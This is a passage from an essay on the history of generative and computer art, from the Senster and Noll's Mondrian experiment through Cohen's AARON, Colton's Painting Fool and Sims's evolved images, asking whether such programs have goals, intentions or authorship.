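Most of the romance came from the labels "male" and "female". A male could not distinguish a female from a visitor with a mirror, so if it was looking for anything, it was looking for light on a sensor. Still, its search was much closer to purpose than anything in *CYSP 1*, because it had a condition that ended it and would continue when no mirror was in reach. This also handles the problem of Perry's pin fairly well. The mobile needed no signal from an absent partner, because the unsatisfied drive was inside the machine. But observers have to look inside the machine to say this, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had told them not to do.

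Edward Ihnatowicz's *Senster* fits the 1943 definition best. Philips commissioned it for the Evoluon, its exhibition building in Eindhoven, where it ran from 1970 to 1974. It was a steel-tube robot more than four metres long, with computer-controlled hydraulic joints modelled on a lobster's claw. Microphones on the head located sounds, and radar units detected movement. The program moved the head towards fairly quiet sounds and gentle movements, and pulled it back from loud noises and sudden gestures. Because the microphones moved with the head, each movement changed the next measurement, and the program used the remaining angle between the head and the sound to make the next correction.

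Visitors shouted and waved at the *Senster*, and took it for a shy or curious animal. Ihnatowicz had the same impression when he cleared his throat while testing the machine and its head came up to him, as if to ask whether he was all right. People who came into the empty hall early in the morning found its head lowered towards the faint sound of its own hydraulic pumps.

The *Senster*'s attention to the pumps is a reason to doubt that it was "curious" about people. A tendency to turn towards quiet sounds would explain both that attention and the visit to Ihnatowicz, while an interest in people would explain only the visit. Ihnatowicz thought the hall's acoustics and the public's unpredictable behaviour made the movements look much more sophisticated than they were. So the *Senster* had a goal in the cybernetic sense, but a simpler one than its visitors supposed.

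### Tinguely's drawing machines

In 1959 the Swiss sculptor Jean Tinguely showed his *Méta-matics* in Paris, drawing machines that had no feedback loop. A visitor clipped in a sheet of paper, chose a pen and started the motor. Wheels and belts shook a loosely jointed arm, which covered the sheet with jerky abstract marks until the visitor decided to stop. One large model reportedly produced about 40,000 drawings at the first Paris Biennale that autumn.

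The *Méta-matics* were lively, noisy and hard to predict, and unlike the *Senster*, they drew. But nothing on the page altered the arm's movement. If somebody removed the paper, the arm would keep scribbling on whatever was underneath. In the 1943 scheme, a *Méta-matic* belongs with the clock and the roulette wheel, since its motor turns regularly and its slack joints add irregularity. It easily counts as generative art, and it is probably the clearest case from these years of functional autonomy without a goal.

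### A picture from calculated chance

The first computer pictures were more like the *Méta-matics* than the *Senster*. In the summer of 1962, A. Michael Noll was a young engineer working on speech at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey. An error in a program run by his colleague Elwyn Berlekamp made the plotter draw a jumble of lines, which Berlekamp jokingly called computer art. According to *A. Michael Noll on When It All Started* (Noll and Bauman, 2025), Noll then decided to make such pictures deliberately. The managers did not want him to use the word "art", so he called the results *Patterns by 7090*, after the IBM computer.

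Noll's programs used pseudorandom numbers, which come from a formula but have no obvious pattern. A toy formula multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on through all sixteen possible values before it repeats. Real generators use much larger numbers, but the same starting number, or seed, still gives the same sequence.

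His best-documented picture imitates a painting. Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917) consists of short black vertical and horizontal bars, scattered over a circle with its edges cropped. Noll (1966), in *Human or Machine*, observed that the bars near the top are shorter, and that their lengths and widths otherwise seem random. His program for *Computer Composition With Lines* (1964) placed each bar as follows:

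1. Choose a position inside a circle with a radius of 450 units, with every location equally likely.
2. Choose vertical or horizontal with equal probability.
3. Choose a width from 7 to 10 plotter lines and a length from 10 to 60 points, again with equal probabilities.
4. If the bar falls inside a parabola at the top of the picture, shorten it by a factor that depends on its distance from the parabola's edge.
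5. Draw the bar as closely spaced parallel lines that slightly overlap.

In the first step, choosing a random angle and a random distance from the centre would crowd half the bars into the innermost quarter of the circle's area. A simple way to avoid this is to choose a random point in the surrounding square and discard it if it falls outside the circle.

With positions in whole units, the program makes about 28 bits of choices for each full-length bar: 19.3 for position, 1 for direction, 2 for width and 5.7 for length. If the choices were truly random, two bars would involve more chance than a whole waltz from the dice game. But if the random-number generator's state fits into one of the computer's 36-bit words, the program can draw at most about 69 billion different pictures, however many bars each has. That is far fewer than the number of waltzes in the dice game.

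The program never examines the picture. It places the hundredth bar without checking whether the first ninety-nine have left a gap, so it has even less in common with LeWitt's drafter than the *Senster* has. Noll did the checking himself, using trial and error until the general effect was reasonably similar to the Mondrian, which means that he looked at a result, compared it with what he wanted and changed the program. This is negative feedback, with Noll setting the goal and making the corrections.

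### Bense and the Stuttgart artists

Georg Nees, a mathematician at Siemens, showed computer drawings at the technical university in Stuttgart in February 1965, two months before Noll's pictures went up at the Howard Wise Gallery in New York. Nees's later *Schotter* ("Gravel") is probably the most familiar picture of this kind. It has 22 rows of 12 squares. The program turns and shifts each square by a random amount, and the permitted range grows from row to row, so the grid is orderly at the top and looks like rubble at the bottom. Frieder Nake, a young mathematician in Stuttgart, showed his plotter drawings later in 1965.

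The philosopher Max Bense, who taught at the university and opened Nees's exhibition, supplied the theory. He wanted to describe art objectively, without appeal to the artist's feelings, and he called the productive part of the project generative aesthetics. It meant finding the rules and operations that, applied to a stock of elements, would methodically produce an aesthetic arrangement. He built on the American mathematician George Birkhoff, who in 1933 had proposed measuring aesthetic value as order divided by complexity. In the version that information theory suggested, redundancy *R* takes the place of order and entropy *H* the place of complexity:

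M = R / H, with R = (H_max − H) / H_max

The formula can be applied to the directions of Noll's bars alone. If vertical and horizontal are equally likely, *H* is at its maximum of 1 bit, *R* is 0 and the picture scores 0. If nine bars in ten are vertical, *H* falls to 0.47, *R* rises to 0.53 and the score is about 1.13. But the score keeps rising as the picture gets duller, and it grows without limit as the share of vertical bars approaches 100%. A formula like this can describe one aspect of a picture, but somebody still has to decide how much order is enough.

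By Nake's later account, a painter at the opening asked Nees whether he could make the computer imitate the painter's way of working. Nees said he could if the painter first told him exactly how he painted. Several artists walked out in anger, and Bense tried to calm them by saying that this was only "artificial art".

Nees's condition was fair, but it is harder to meet than it seems. Noll could name the circle, the shortened bars and the scatter in the Mondrian, but he still had to adjust his program by eye. A painter may be unable to state a complete procedure in advance, because many of his choices depend on what is already on the canvas. A program that worked the same way would also have to examine the unfinished picture.

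The public soon got used to the pictures. Studio International (May 1967) printed a prize-winning graphic by Nake next to an ellipse that L. W. Barnum had made by accident while using a plotter to study something else. Randomness became such a familiar device that people called the whole field "random art" (Grba, 2023, *Renegade X*), but it soon proved a poor source of spontaneity. Nake turned against the field in a 1971 essay, "There Should Be No Computer Art", arguing that it gave the art market a new fashion but had added nothing new aesthetically.

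### Noll's Mondrian experiment

Noll showed his computer picture and one by Mondrian to 100 people, all but two of them employees of Bell Laboratories. He photocopied both pictures so that neither the paint nor the print quality would reveal which was the computer's, and he varied which one was labeled A. One questionnaire asked which picture the person preferred. Another explained that one picture was by Mondrian and the other by a computer, and asked which was the computer's. Half the subjects got the preference question first, and the order did not detectably affect the answers.

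Fifty-nine preferred the computer picture, and only 28 identified it correctly. Among the 34 people who said they liked abstract art, 76% preferred it.

The 59% is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, the computer picture would get 59 or more votes about 4.4% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. Counting equally lopsided results in Mondrian's favour raises that to 8.9%. Noll also reported a chi-square of 149.8 for the link between having a technical job and identifying the picture. This must be a mistake, because the statistic cannot exceed 100 in a two-by-two table of 100 people. His percentages give about 4.05, which still indicates a modest link.

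The 28% figure is solid. People who could not tell the pictures apart would have been right about half the time, so these subjects must have seen a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Noll's explanation was that many of them, especially the non-technical staff, expected a computer to be orderly and took randomness for human creativity. Noll has since likened the experiment to Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, but his subjects could tell the two pictures apart and misidentified them because they had a mistaken idea of what computers do.

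The experiment provides only narrow evidence about intention. People without art training could not reliably tell from these two patterns which one a painter had composed bar by bar. The experiment does not compare an intended picture with an unintended one, because Noll meant his picture to look like a Mondrian and kept changing the program until it did. He had no intention for each particular bar, but his subjects did not notice this, at least in a photocopy.

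Noll thought the result raised doubts about how much an artist's emotions matter to what a work communicates. Decades later, a critic replying to him in The New York Review of Books accused him of failing to distinguish art from research, and considered his pride in the preference vote philistine. The critic is right that such a vote is weak evidence of merit, but Noll had conceded in 1966 that a jury cannot determine merit. A better objection is that he compared only one painting with one output of the program, and showed them to engineers and office staff.

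### Registering a random picture

In the same paper, Noll wrote that the computer "functioned only as a medium" under the complete control of the program. A year later, although the machine had not changed, he described it as "not just an inanimate tool but an intellectual and active creative partner". The first description was about who specified the picture and the second, more or less, about how much the computer could surprise him, so both can be true of the same program. Only the word "intellectual" goes beyond this, and his programs of the time give little support for it.

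The United States Copyright Office had to choose between descriptions of this kind when Noll wanted to register *Gaussian-Quadratic* (1963). According to the Computer History Museum's *Gaussian-Quadratic* page, the program joined 100 points generated by a pair of equations. Noll wanted the copyright so that he could stop people from photographing the work, because AT&T, which part-owned the laboratories, disliked the publicity around the New York exhibition.

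Noll described the exchange to Dodds (2023), in *The Interview*. The office first refused to register the picture because a computer had made it, and only a human's work could qualify. Noll replied that a human had written the program, which included some random elements. The office then said it could not register anything done randomly. Noll explained that an algorithm had calculated the numbers, which only looked random to people. The office accepted this and registered the picture.

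His answer was true, but it is hard to see why it should have mattered. If he had taken the same numbers from a table made with dice, he would have written the same equations, had the same idea of the result and been just as surprised by the lines, and the picture would have been identical. Calculating the numbers did let him run the program again and get exactly the same picture, which rolling dice would not have done.

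## Programs presented as artists: AARON and The Painting Fool, 1973 to 2016

Noll's program placed each bar of its imitation Mondrian without checking where the others were. The English painter Harold Cohen thought computer art in general lacked this kind of checking. In *On Purpose*, Cohen (1974) argued that artists keep responding to what is already on the canvas, and that a program that only stretches or rotates an existing picture has little in common with how people make art. He spent the next four decades on AARON, a program that used its own unfinished drawing to decide what to do next.

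Cohen had shown paintings made partly by rule at the Venice Biennale in 1966. He recalled in *Forty-Five Years Later…* (2007) that he spattered paint on a canvas to make a kind of terrain, then followed rules for how a line should move through it. In 1968 he learned to program at the University of California, San Diego. He began AARON in about 1973, around the time of a stay at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, to find the minimum conditions under which a set of marks works as an image.

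### How AARON made a drawing

In *What is an Image?* (1979), Cohen describes a program that started each drawing with a blank sheet and about 300 if-then rules. Each rule tested the state of the drawing and specified an action. The program had no camera, no stock of shapes and no picture to copy. Cohen had built in three distinctions at the outset: figure from ground, closed forms from open ones, and inside from outside.

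The rules worked at several levels. The top level decided how to start, how crowded different areas should be and when to stop. Below it, one part of the program found space on the sheet, another developed the figures, and others drew the lines. No part held a plan of the finished drawing. A typical figure developed like this:

1. The program checked what it had done so far. If the last figure was open, enough figures were already on the sheet, enough of those were open and enough space was left, the next figure would be closed.
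2. It settled the details by weighted chance. In one of Cohen's examples, it gave a closed loop two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time.
3. It drew the outline, often by repeating a simple cycle such as "go, turn".
4. It examined the shape that had resulted and chose a way to continue, such as shading it, dividing it or drawing another form inside. If the outline had turned out long and narrow, some of these options were no longer available.
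5. After three developments at most, and usually fewer, it moved on to another figure.

AARON used a record of the page to keep figure and ground apart. It divided the sheet into a grid of cells and stored, for each cell, which figure occupied it and whether it held a line, a junction or unused space inside a form. When a new line was about to run into an existing figure, the program changed the line's course. These changes produced many of the odder shapes.

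Chance had a different role in AARON than in the dice games, because each figure AARON drew depended on the ones before it. Cohen described the principle as defining a space within which any choice would do as well as any other, and then choosing at random.

### The freehand line

Cohen wanted AARON's lines to look hand-drawn, and he thought he could achieve this by copying how people steer a pencil. He compared the task to turning a car off a main road into a narrow driveway. The program fixed a line's start and end points and its direction at each. Then it set a series of intermediate signposts and steered the pen towards each in turn, usually without reaching it.

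In 2023, Cohen's studio manager found an early version of the code on a strip of teletype paper. Cohen's son Paul, a computer scientist, worked out what it did. At each step, the program finds the direction of the destination, picks a random angle within a wedge around that direction, draws a short segment, and starts again from where the segment ended. If the pen is close to the destination but still well off course, the program narrows the wedge.

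This is the error correction of the steering machine in the 1943 discussion of purpose, with random disturbances added. Suppose the pen is a small distance *y* to one side of the straight route, with a distance *d* still to go, and each segment has length *r*. Aiming at the destination again after every segment gives approximately

y′ = (1 − r/d) y + a random nudge

With segments one unit long, the pen removes 1% of its sideways error per step when it is 100 units from the end and 10% when it is 10 units from the end. The line therefore wanders at first and wanders less near the end.

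Paul Cohen points out that the program itself adds the random nudges that it then corrects, and would otherwise draw a perfectly straight line. His father thought viewers would read the corrections as signs of intention, and admitted in 1979 that this part of the program mainly served to sustain an illusion. So much care may have been unnecessary, since for about two years AARON shaded its figures with mechanical straight lines because that was faster, and only two people ever remarked on it.

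The errors were real when AARON drew on paper. For exhibitions in 1977 at Documenta in Kassel and the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam, Cohen built a two-wheeled robot called a turtle, which carried a pen across large sheets on the floor. The turtle drifted off course as it drove, so a sonar system gave the program its position to within about a fifth of an inch. If someone picked the turtle up in the middle of a drawing and put it down in the wrong place, it found its way back and faced the right direction again.

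Eby's drawing robot would not have tried to return. AARON with its turtle did have the goal, by the 1943 definition, of bringing each line to its end point. But the sonar located only the turtle, and AARON's record contained what the program had drawn, whether or not it was still on the paper. If a visitor had rubbed out a figure, AARON would presumably have gone on steering around the empty space. AARON had no comparable goal for the drawing as a whole. Cohen wrote that it could not judge one of its drawings better than another, because art has no equivalent of the good and bad moves in chess.

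Most visitors first assumed that the "real" artist had made the drawings beforehand and fed them to the machine. After Cohen corrected them, they talked about the machine as if it were a human artist, and agreed that it was good-natured and rather witty. They also recognised animals, landscapes and, once, San Francisco in the drawings, although AARON had no information about any of these. Cohen concluded that marks can seem meaningful without anyone intending to communicate, provided that viewers believe somebody made them deliberately. If he was right, the visitors' sense that AARON meant something is evidence of how they interpreted the drawings and doesn't show that AARON intended anything.

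### Bodies, plants and colour

Until 1980, AARON drew closed shapes without first building any representation of them. That year Cohen became interested in the moment when a young child's scribble spreads outwards and becomes a line around the rest. He changed the program so that it first built a hidden core and then drew a line around it. A colleague asked whether AARON could draw a realistic animal. Cohen had never drawn animals, so he gave the program a crude stick figure as the core, and the outlines it produced looked startlingly like African rock drawings.

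In *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* (1988), Cohen explains how this grew into a method for drawing people. AARON had a list of body parts, a table of their typical dimensions, the positions of the joints and how far each could bend, and rules for how a body balances and gestures. It chose a type of scene, which might call for "some" people, meaning none to four. For each person, it posed a stick figure and thickened it with lines that loosely followed muscles and bones. It then drew an outline around this core, keeping the pen close for a hand and letting it stray further for a thigh. For plants, it had rules for how they branch, how thick their limbs are and how their leaves cluster, but no descriptions of particular species.

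AARON could not erase, so it drew the nearest things first and stopped later lines when they reached a cell already taken. At first it allotted space only on the paper, and the people it drew often stood on each other's feet. Cohen fixed this by having the program also keep a floor plan of the imaginary garden.

AARON's figures were like flat cutouts until 1988, when Cohen began replacing them with three-dimensional ones based on points he had measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton. This made it harder to determine which part of a body hid another. *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1995) gives a simplified rule for a figure facing the viewer. If the left wrist is nearer than the left elbow, the elbow is nearer than the shoulder, and the wrist is to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right shoulder, then the arm hides part of the torso and AARON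 must draw the arm first.

Colour took Cohen the longest to program. He could not say how he chose colours himself, and AARON could not look at a picture and adjust it as a painter does. He made progress in 1992 by having the program mainly control how light or dark each colour was, which he had long told his students mattered more than hue. Later he added "colour chords", sets of colours with fixed relationships.

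Eventually Cohen replaced the growing list of colour rules with a much shorter procedure, which he thought coloured better than he did. In *Driving the Creative Machine* (2010) he said that he couldn't see why it worked so well, and could not have coloured a picture that way himself. (The talk is less reliable on dates. It puts the first breakthrough in the mid-1980s, just after an IBM computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which happened in 1997.) His puzzlement shows how far the procedure was from his own habits as a painter, but it doesn't show that AARON wanted anything from its colours.

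### What Cohen kept

Cohen wrote the rules, AARON applied them to each drawing as it developed, and Cohen decided what to do with the results. The largest change over the years was who did the colouring.

| Decision | About 1979 | About 2007 | 2010 to 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for making and combining forms | Cohen, in code | Cohen, in code | Cohen, in code |
| The figures in a particular drawing and where they go | AARON, during the run | AARON, during the run | AARON, during the run |
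| Colour | Cohen, by hand | AARON, during the run | Cohen, with paint and later on a touch screen |
| Which drawings to print or work up | Cohen | Cohen | Cohen |
| Revising the program | Cohen | Cohen | Cohen |

By 2007 Cohen could start AARON at bedtime and find a hundred new images in the morning. He regretted that it could not choose which ones to print, or identify the implications of its own work and move on to something new.

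The most important task Cohen kept for himself was revising the program, but even there he could not always get the result he wanted. In 2009 he stopped writing separate code for each kind of plant and had AARON build its forms from small hexagonal cells, with rules for where a new cell could attach. When he wrote rules to produce an octopus or a fish, the results were hopeless. The method worked only when he thought about how the cells attached and ignored what the form would look like. He could specify the procedure precisely, but he could get the images he wanted only by keeping those he liked and abandoning the others.

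### Assistant, adjunct artist, collaborator

Cohen's descriptions of his program did not move steadily from tool to artist. In 1974 he described a forerunner of AARON that drew freehand lines between numbered cells on a grid. It had made almost 300 drawings in four weeks at a museum in La Jolla, California, and needed people only to change the paper and look after the pens. Each level of the program got its purpose from the level above, and the top level got its purpose from Cohen, who wrote, "I am the purpose-formulating mechanism for the programme as a whole".

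In 1979 Harold Cohen denied that AARON was an "artists' tool", because nobody used it interactively to carry out their own decisions. He also wrote that "AARON is not an artist", although it took over some of the functions that normally require one. In 1982, according to Boing Boing's *How an AI drawing program shook the art world in the 1970s* (2023), he wrote that AARON was "clearly not a tool in an orthodox sense". By 1988 he was calling it both "something very like an artist's assistant" and a "sophisticated adjunct artist".

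In the 1995 article, Cohen said AARON's paintings proved that machines could do some things people had assumed required thought, but he refused to treat them as proof that machines can think or create. He was just as impatient with philosophers who ruled out computer art by definition, and asked them, "If it is not thinking, what exactly is it doing?"

*Harold Cohen and AARON* (Sundararajan, 2021), by a psychologist who corresponded with Cohen for years, quotes an email he wrote in February 2005. Cohen said that he could change the rules and AARON could not, so he regarded AARON as "the most remarkable artist's assistant in history, not as an artist". In another email that month, he explained why he still wanted it to be autonomous: "To be god. To leave something behind that never existed before."

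By 2009 AARON could handle form, composition and colour without Cohen. He had wanted the program to be autonomous, but now that it was close to being so, he was miserable and felt that his dialogue with it had ended. In 2010, "for want of anything better to do", he painted over the grey backgrounds of some small printed panels, and within months he was working over all of AARON's images by hand. He described himself that year as "relinquishing my exclusive role as rule-giver and becoming collaborator". In 2011 he told an interviewer that "I no longer think very much about the program's autonomy." In *Fingerpainting for the 21st Century*, written less than three months before his death, Cohen (2016) still calls AARON "my collaborator".

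Cohen began calling AARON a collaborator instead of an assistant just after he had stopped using it for colouring. The new word described how he worked with the program, and it can't be evidence that the program had gained intentions.

Cohen was less consistent about creativity. Sundararajan (2013), in *Mind, Machine, and Creativity*, writes that Cohen always rejected claims of machine creativity. Cohen told the New York radio station WNYC that a creative act has to leave its creator with a different model of the world. AARON kept no memory between drawings in 1979 and never learned to revise itself. But in the 2010 talk Cohen called his dialogue with AARON "an example of machine creativity, albeit a small one". These statements are consistent if the creativity belonged to Cohen and AARON together, since Cohen did change his mind in response to what the program drew.

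In Discover's *Artificial Genius* (1996), Boden raised the question of who deserves credit for AARON's work for a general audience. The creative intelligence may have been Cohen's, since AARON only did what he had programmed, but he could not predict what it would do. Unpredictability is a weaker reason to credit AARON than it seems, because nobody could predict the waltzes from the dice game either. A better reason is that AARON fitted each figure to the figures already there.

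### The Painting Fool

The British computer scientist Simon Colton wanted his program to be accepted as an artist, a status Cohen had never sought for AARON. He developed The Painting Fool during the 2000s, and its website described it in the first person as "a computer program, and an aspiring painter".

Colton thought people called software uncreative because of how it worked as well as what it made. In a 2008 paper, *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, he proposed that software needs to show skill, appreciation (some ability to assess what it makes) and imagination. If it lacks any one of them, he argued, it will seem uncreative however good its pictures are. He and his colleagues later added other qualities, including learning, reflection, intentionality and accountability (being able to explain what it had done). They also wanted programmers to keep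 handing decisions over to the software, first about how to paint and then about what to paint and why.

An early attempt at the "why" was a collage program that Anna Krzeczkowska, Colton and two colleagues described in *Automated Collage Generation – With Intent* (2010). It took a news story, extracted keywords, searched for matching pictures and arranged them. From an article about the war in Afghanistan it made a collage that included a warplane, an explosion, a family and a field of graves. Because nobody had picked the story or the images, the paper suggested that at least part of the collage's purpose came from the software. But the programmers, like Cage with his coins, intended the procedure and not the particular result, and it doesn't follow that the software intended the result.

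The version that Colton showed in Paris in 2013, in an exhibition called *You Can't Know my Mind*, went further. It painted portraits of visitors, roughly as follows:

1. It read recent articles from The Guardian and scored how positive or negative their language was. The average set its "mood".
2. If the mood was very negative, it refused to paint. It told the visitor why, and quoted a gloomy phrase from an article.
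3. Otherwise it chose an adjective to suit the mood, such as "bleary", asked the visitor for a suitable expression and took a photograph.
4. It applied image filters to the photograph to make a preparatory picture that fitted the adjective.
5. It painted the portrait on a screen with simulated pencils, pastels or paints.
6. It assessed how well the finished portrait conveyed the adjective, and printed a commentary that said whether it had succeeded.

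For the assessments, The Painting Fool used DARCI, a system from Brigham Young University whose neural networks had learned from examples labelled by people to connect images with adjectives.

AARON could not refuse requests because, as Cohen noted in 1988, it had no mechanism for taking instructions. The Painting Fool could reject commissions because Colton had given it a way to receive them and a rule for turning them down. He wanted the software to be unpredictable but still able to explain its decisions, so he did not want the refusals to be random. Even Colton could not know what mood the software would be in without knowing the day's news.

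The Painting Fool's moods were simulated, and Colton did not claim that it felt them. He and Geraint Wiggins defined their field in 2012 as the study of systems with behaviours "that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". On this approach, describing a program as having intentions is justified when observers who know how it works find that they can no longer avoid doing so. In a chapter published the same year, Colton hoped that people would one day accept The Painting Fool as creative because they had run out of good reasons not to.

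### Whose reasons were they?

Suppose The Painting Fool refused to paint a visitor's portrait and cited a report about a famine. The explanation would be accurate, if incomplete, because the program would have painted the portrait had the news been more cheerful. Another program might refuse one visitor in ten at random and then look up a sad quotation to print. A single visitor couldn't tell the two programs apart, but anyone who could change the articles would soon see the difference. Colton's program has the better claim to be giving a reason, because its explanation identifies a cause of the refusal.

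People can't always explain their own choices accurately. In an experiment reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. It would be unfair to require a program to explain its own workings perfectly when people can't do so either.

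But on the standard view of agency, a reason for acting requires a goal as well as a cause. A painter in low spirits might refuse a commission to spare herself the effort or to avoid making a bad picture. The Painting Fool's refusal served no such goal. Its mood was a number that determined which part of the program ran, so the mood explains the refusal only as a cause, much as a flat battery explains why a phone has switched off.

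The portraits are a better case. Once the program had settled on "bleary", it had a target, a way of choosing how to reach it and a test of the result, so it would have been useful to predict its choices by assuming that it aimed to make a bleary picture. However, the final check came only after the painting was finished, so the program could use it to report failure but not to adjust the portrait along the way, as AARON adjusted a line while drawing it.

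The philosopher Anscomb, in *Creating Art with AI*, would still deny that such a target gave the program reasons of its own. Her example is AICAN, a later neural-network system that its developer credited as the sole creator of its pictures, but her argument applies equally well to Colton's program. She adopts Berys Gaut's account, in which creativity requires knowing how to produce something of value and being able to evaluate one's progress towards it. She argues that software has no beliefs or intentions to guide it, so it follows "the reasons of others" when it generates and assesses pictures. She still gives the software some credit for how a work looks, because its contribution is neither random nor accidental.

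LeWitt's drafters followed his reasons, and a portrait painter may follow a client's, so getting one's reasons from somebody else can't be the whole problem with Colton's program. A drafter also had reasons of her own for going along with LeWitt, such as her wages or her respect for him, and she would have stopped if they no longer held. Colton's program had no reason for going along with him. Even if it refused a visitor, it was doing exactly what he had set it up to do.

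Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie and Mark Bishop, who also work on computational creativity, made a more general objection in 2015. They distinguished weak computational creativity, which only simulates the human kind, from a strong kind that would require real understanding, and argued that programs can achieve only the weak kind. They relied on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding the language. If they are right, no addition to The Painting Fool's behaviour could have made it creative in the strong sense. Their objection is hard to weigh against Colton's project because it would apply equally to a program that revised all of its own aims.

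Colton later helped to set a stricter standard than his exhibition had met. In a 2017 paper, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Colton proposed repeatedly asking a creative system "why?" For the refusal in Paris, these questions would soon lead back to Colton. The program turned people away because its mood was bad, and its mood was bad because of the news. But a bad mood led to refusal only because Colton had written that rule, which he did to change what people thought of software. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton suggested that a system would have a purpose of its own only if something were at stake for it, as survival is for an organism. The news could not affect whether The Painting Fool kept running.

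## Images and creatures bred by artificial evolution, 1986 to 2026

In artificial evolution, a program generates many candidates at once, and their traits determine which ones leave descendants. People began breeding pictures this way in the 1980s, choosing the survivors by eye. Later, programmers automated the choice with rules, and the results often satisfied those rules in ways nobody had wanted.

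### One generation

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) borrows two terms from biology. The genotype is the coded description of a candidate, often a list of numbers, and the phenotype is the picture or creature that a program builds from it. In each generation, the program builds the phenotypes, a person or a rule scores them, and the program copies the genotypes of those that score best, with random changes.

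Sims scaled each number, or gene, to lie between 0 and 1. When his program copied a gene, it added a random amount between −*d* and *d* with probability *m*, and kept the result within bounds. He found *m* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4 useful, though these values produce far more mutation than living things undergo.

Suppose a program draws a trunk with two matching branches at the top. Gene 1 sets the trunk's length and gene 2 the branches' length, each up to 10 cm. Gene 3 sets how far the branches lean from the vertical, up to 90°. The drawing's height in centimetres is

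height = 10 g₁ + 10 g₂ cos(90° × g₃)

A parent with the genes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 might have these four children:

| Child | Genes | Change | Height (cm) | Width (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 | None | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| B | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50 | Longer trunk | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| C | 0.50, 0.40, 0.85 | Flatter branches | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| D | 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 | Longer, steeper branches | 10.7 | 3.7 |

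Child A is not unusual, since all three genes remain unmutated 51% of the time. Someone choosing by eye might keep C for its spreading crown. A fitness function (a written scoring rule) that rewards height would keep B. Under that rule, the drawings would eventually approach the tallest one possible, with the trunk and both branches at full length and pointing straight up. That drawing is a vertical line 20 cm long, not the tree that whoever wrote the rule probably wanted.

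### Breeding by eye

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His program drew branching stick figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine genes. He picked one figure from the screen, the program replaced the others with that figure's mutant offspring, and he picked again. Dawkins wanted to show how far small changes can accumulate. He had expected only tree-like shapes and was astonished when he bred figures that looked like insects.

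The artist William Latham and the IBM researcher Stephen Todd applied the method to computer sculptures, which their program built by joining simple solids and cutting them out of one another. Galanter compares the results to insect larvae and crustaceans, and says they are arguably the first evolutionary art made with a computer. Latham thought of himself as a gardener who designs a world and then breeds things in it.

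Sims started with plants grown from 21 genes. At his mutation rate, about four genes changed in each child, and fewer than one child in a hundred was an exact copy. Breeding an acceptable plant usually took 5 to 20 generations. Mutation could not add genes, so he could breed only the kinds of plant that his growth rules allowed.

For images, Sims removed this limit by using formulas as genotypes. A formula took the position (*x*, *y*) of each dot and gave its colour. A mutation could turn |*x*| into cos *x*, put *x* inside a larger expression such as *x* × 0.3, or copy one part of the formula over another, so formulas could grow. The program showed 20 to 40 images at a time, and the user chose one or two as parents. Good images often took 10 to 40 generations. Sims noticed that users usually gave up trying to understand why a formula produced its picture. He described one of his images as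 "extinct", because he had bred it before the program could save genotypes.

Even here the computer did a little of the selecting, by estimating how long each formula would take to run and discarding the slow ones before anyone saw them.

The information measure from the dice games gives a rough idea of how much the person contributed. Picking one image out of 20 carries at most 4.3 bits, so 20 generations of picking carry up to 86 bits, nearly twice what the dice contribute to a waltz. Picking one image from 400 unrelated ones would carry only 8.6 bits. Breeding gives the person much more influence because each choice changes what the program offers next.

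### Is choosing a kind of authorship?

Galanter answers that most writing about art since Duchamp has treated selection as a form of authorship. Duchamp exhibited ordinary manufactured objects that he had chosen, including a urinal. By that standard, someone who breeds an image is at least one of its authors. Galanter also notes, as a reason for doubt, that Latham, Sims and their audiences could choose only among alternatives the computer had created.

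The doubt that choosing makes someone an author seems serious. Duchamp could pick anything in the shops and decided that what he picked should count as art, while someone with 20 images on a screen can't ask for one that isn't there. In Sims's installation *Galapagos*, from the 1990s, visitors stood on sensor pads in front of the evolving forms they preferred, and so decided which ones reproduced. Scott Draves's *Electric Sheep* collects preferences over the internet from people who use it as a screen saver. The public does the choosing in both works, so if choosing were enough, each would have many authors, but people still call them Sims's and Draves's.

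Dawkins suggested another reason for doubt. He thought that a person who breeds a biomorph is really finding it, because every possible figure already has a place in the space that the genes define. But we still say that novelists write their books, even though every possible novel of a given length also has a place among the possible strings of letters.

Whether the person choosing counts as an author depends largely on how she chooses. Sims described some users who had a goal and kept picking whatever came closest to it, and others who followed anything interesting. Someone with a goal intends a particular result and uses each choice to get closer to it, much as Noll adjusted his program to make its output look more like a Mondrian. It seems fair to call that person a part-author even if she wrote no code. Someone who follows whatever interests her has only a series of preferences, although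 she may form an intention along the way, for instance when she notices something like a face and starts breeding for it. Latham and Sims have a stronger claim to authorship than either kind of user because they also built the systems they chose from.

### When a rule does the choosing

Galanter writes that artists have no algorithm for judging aesthetics, so they have to score each candidate themselves, and that this slow process severely limits the number of candidates and generations. Peter Todd (not Latham's collaborator) and Gregory Werner, who worked on evolving music, called this the fitness bottleneck.

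Sims avoided it in 1994 by breeding for something a computer can measure. His virtual creatures had bodies of jointed blocks and "brains" of small networks that took signals from sensors and drove the joints. Bodies and brains evolved together in a simulated physical world, with separate runs for swimming, walking and jumping. A run might have 300 creatures and 100 generations, which makes up to 30,000 trials of about ten simulated seconds each. A person would need 83 hours to watch them all, while his supercomputer needed about three to run them.

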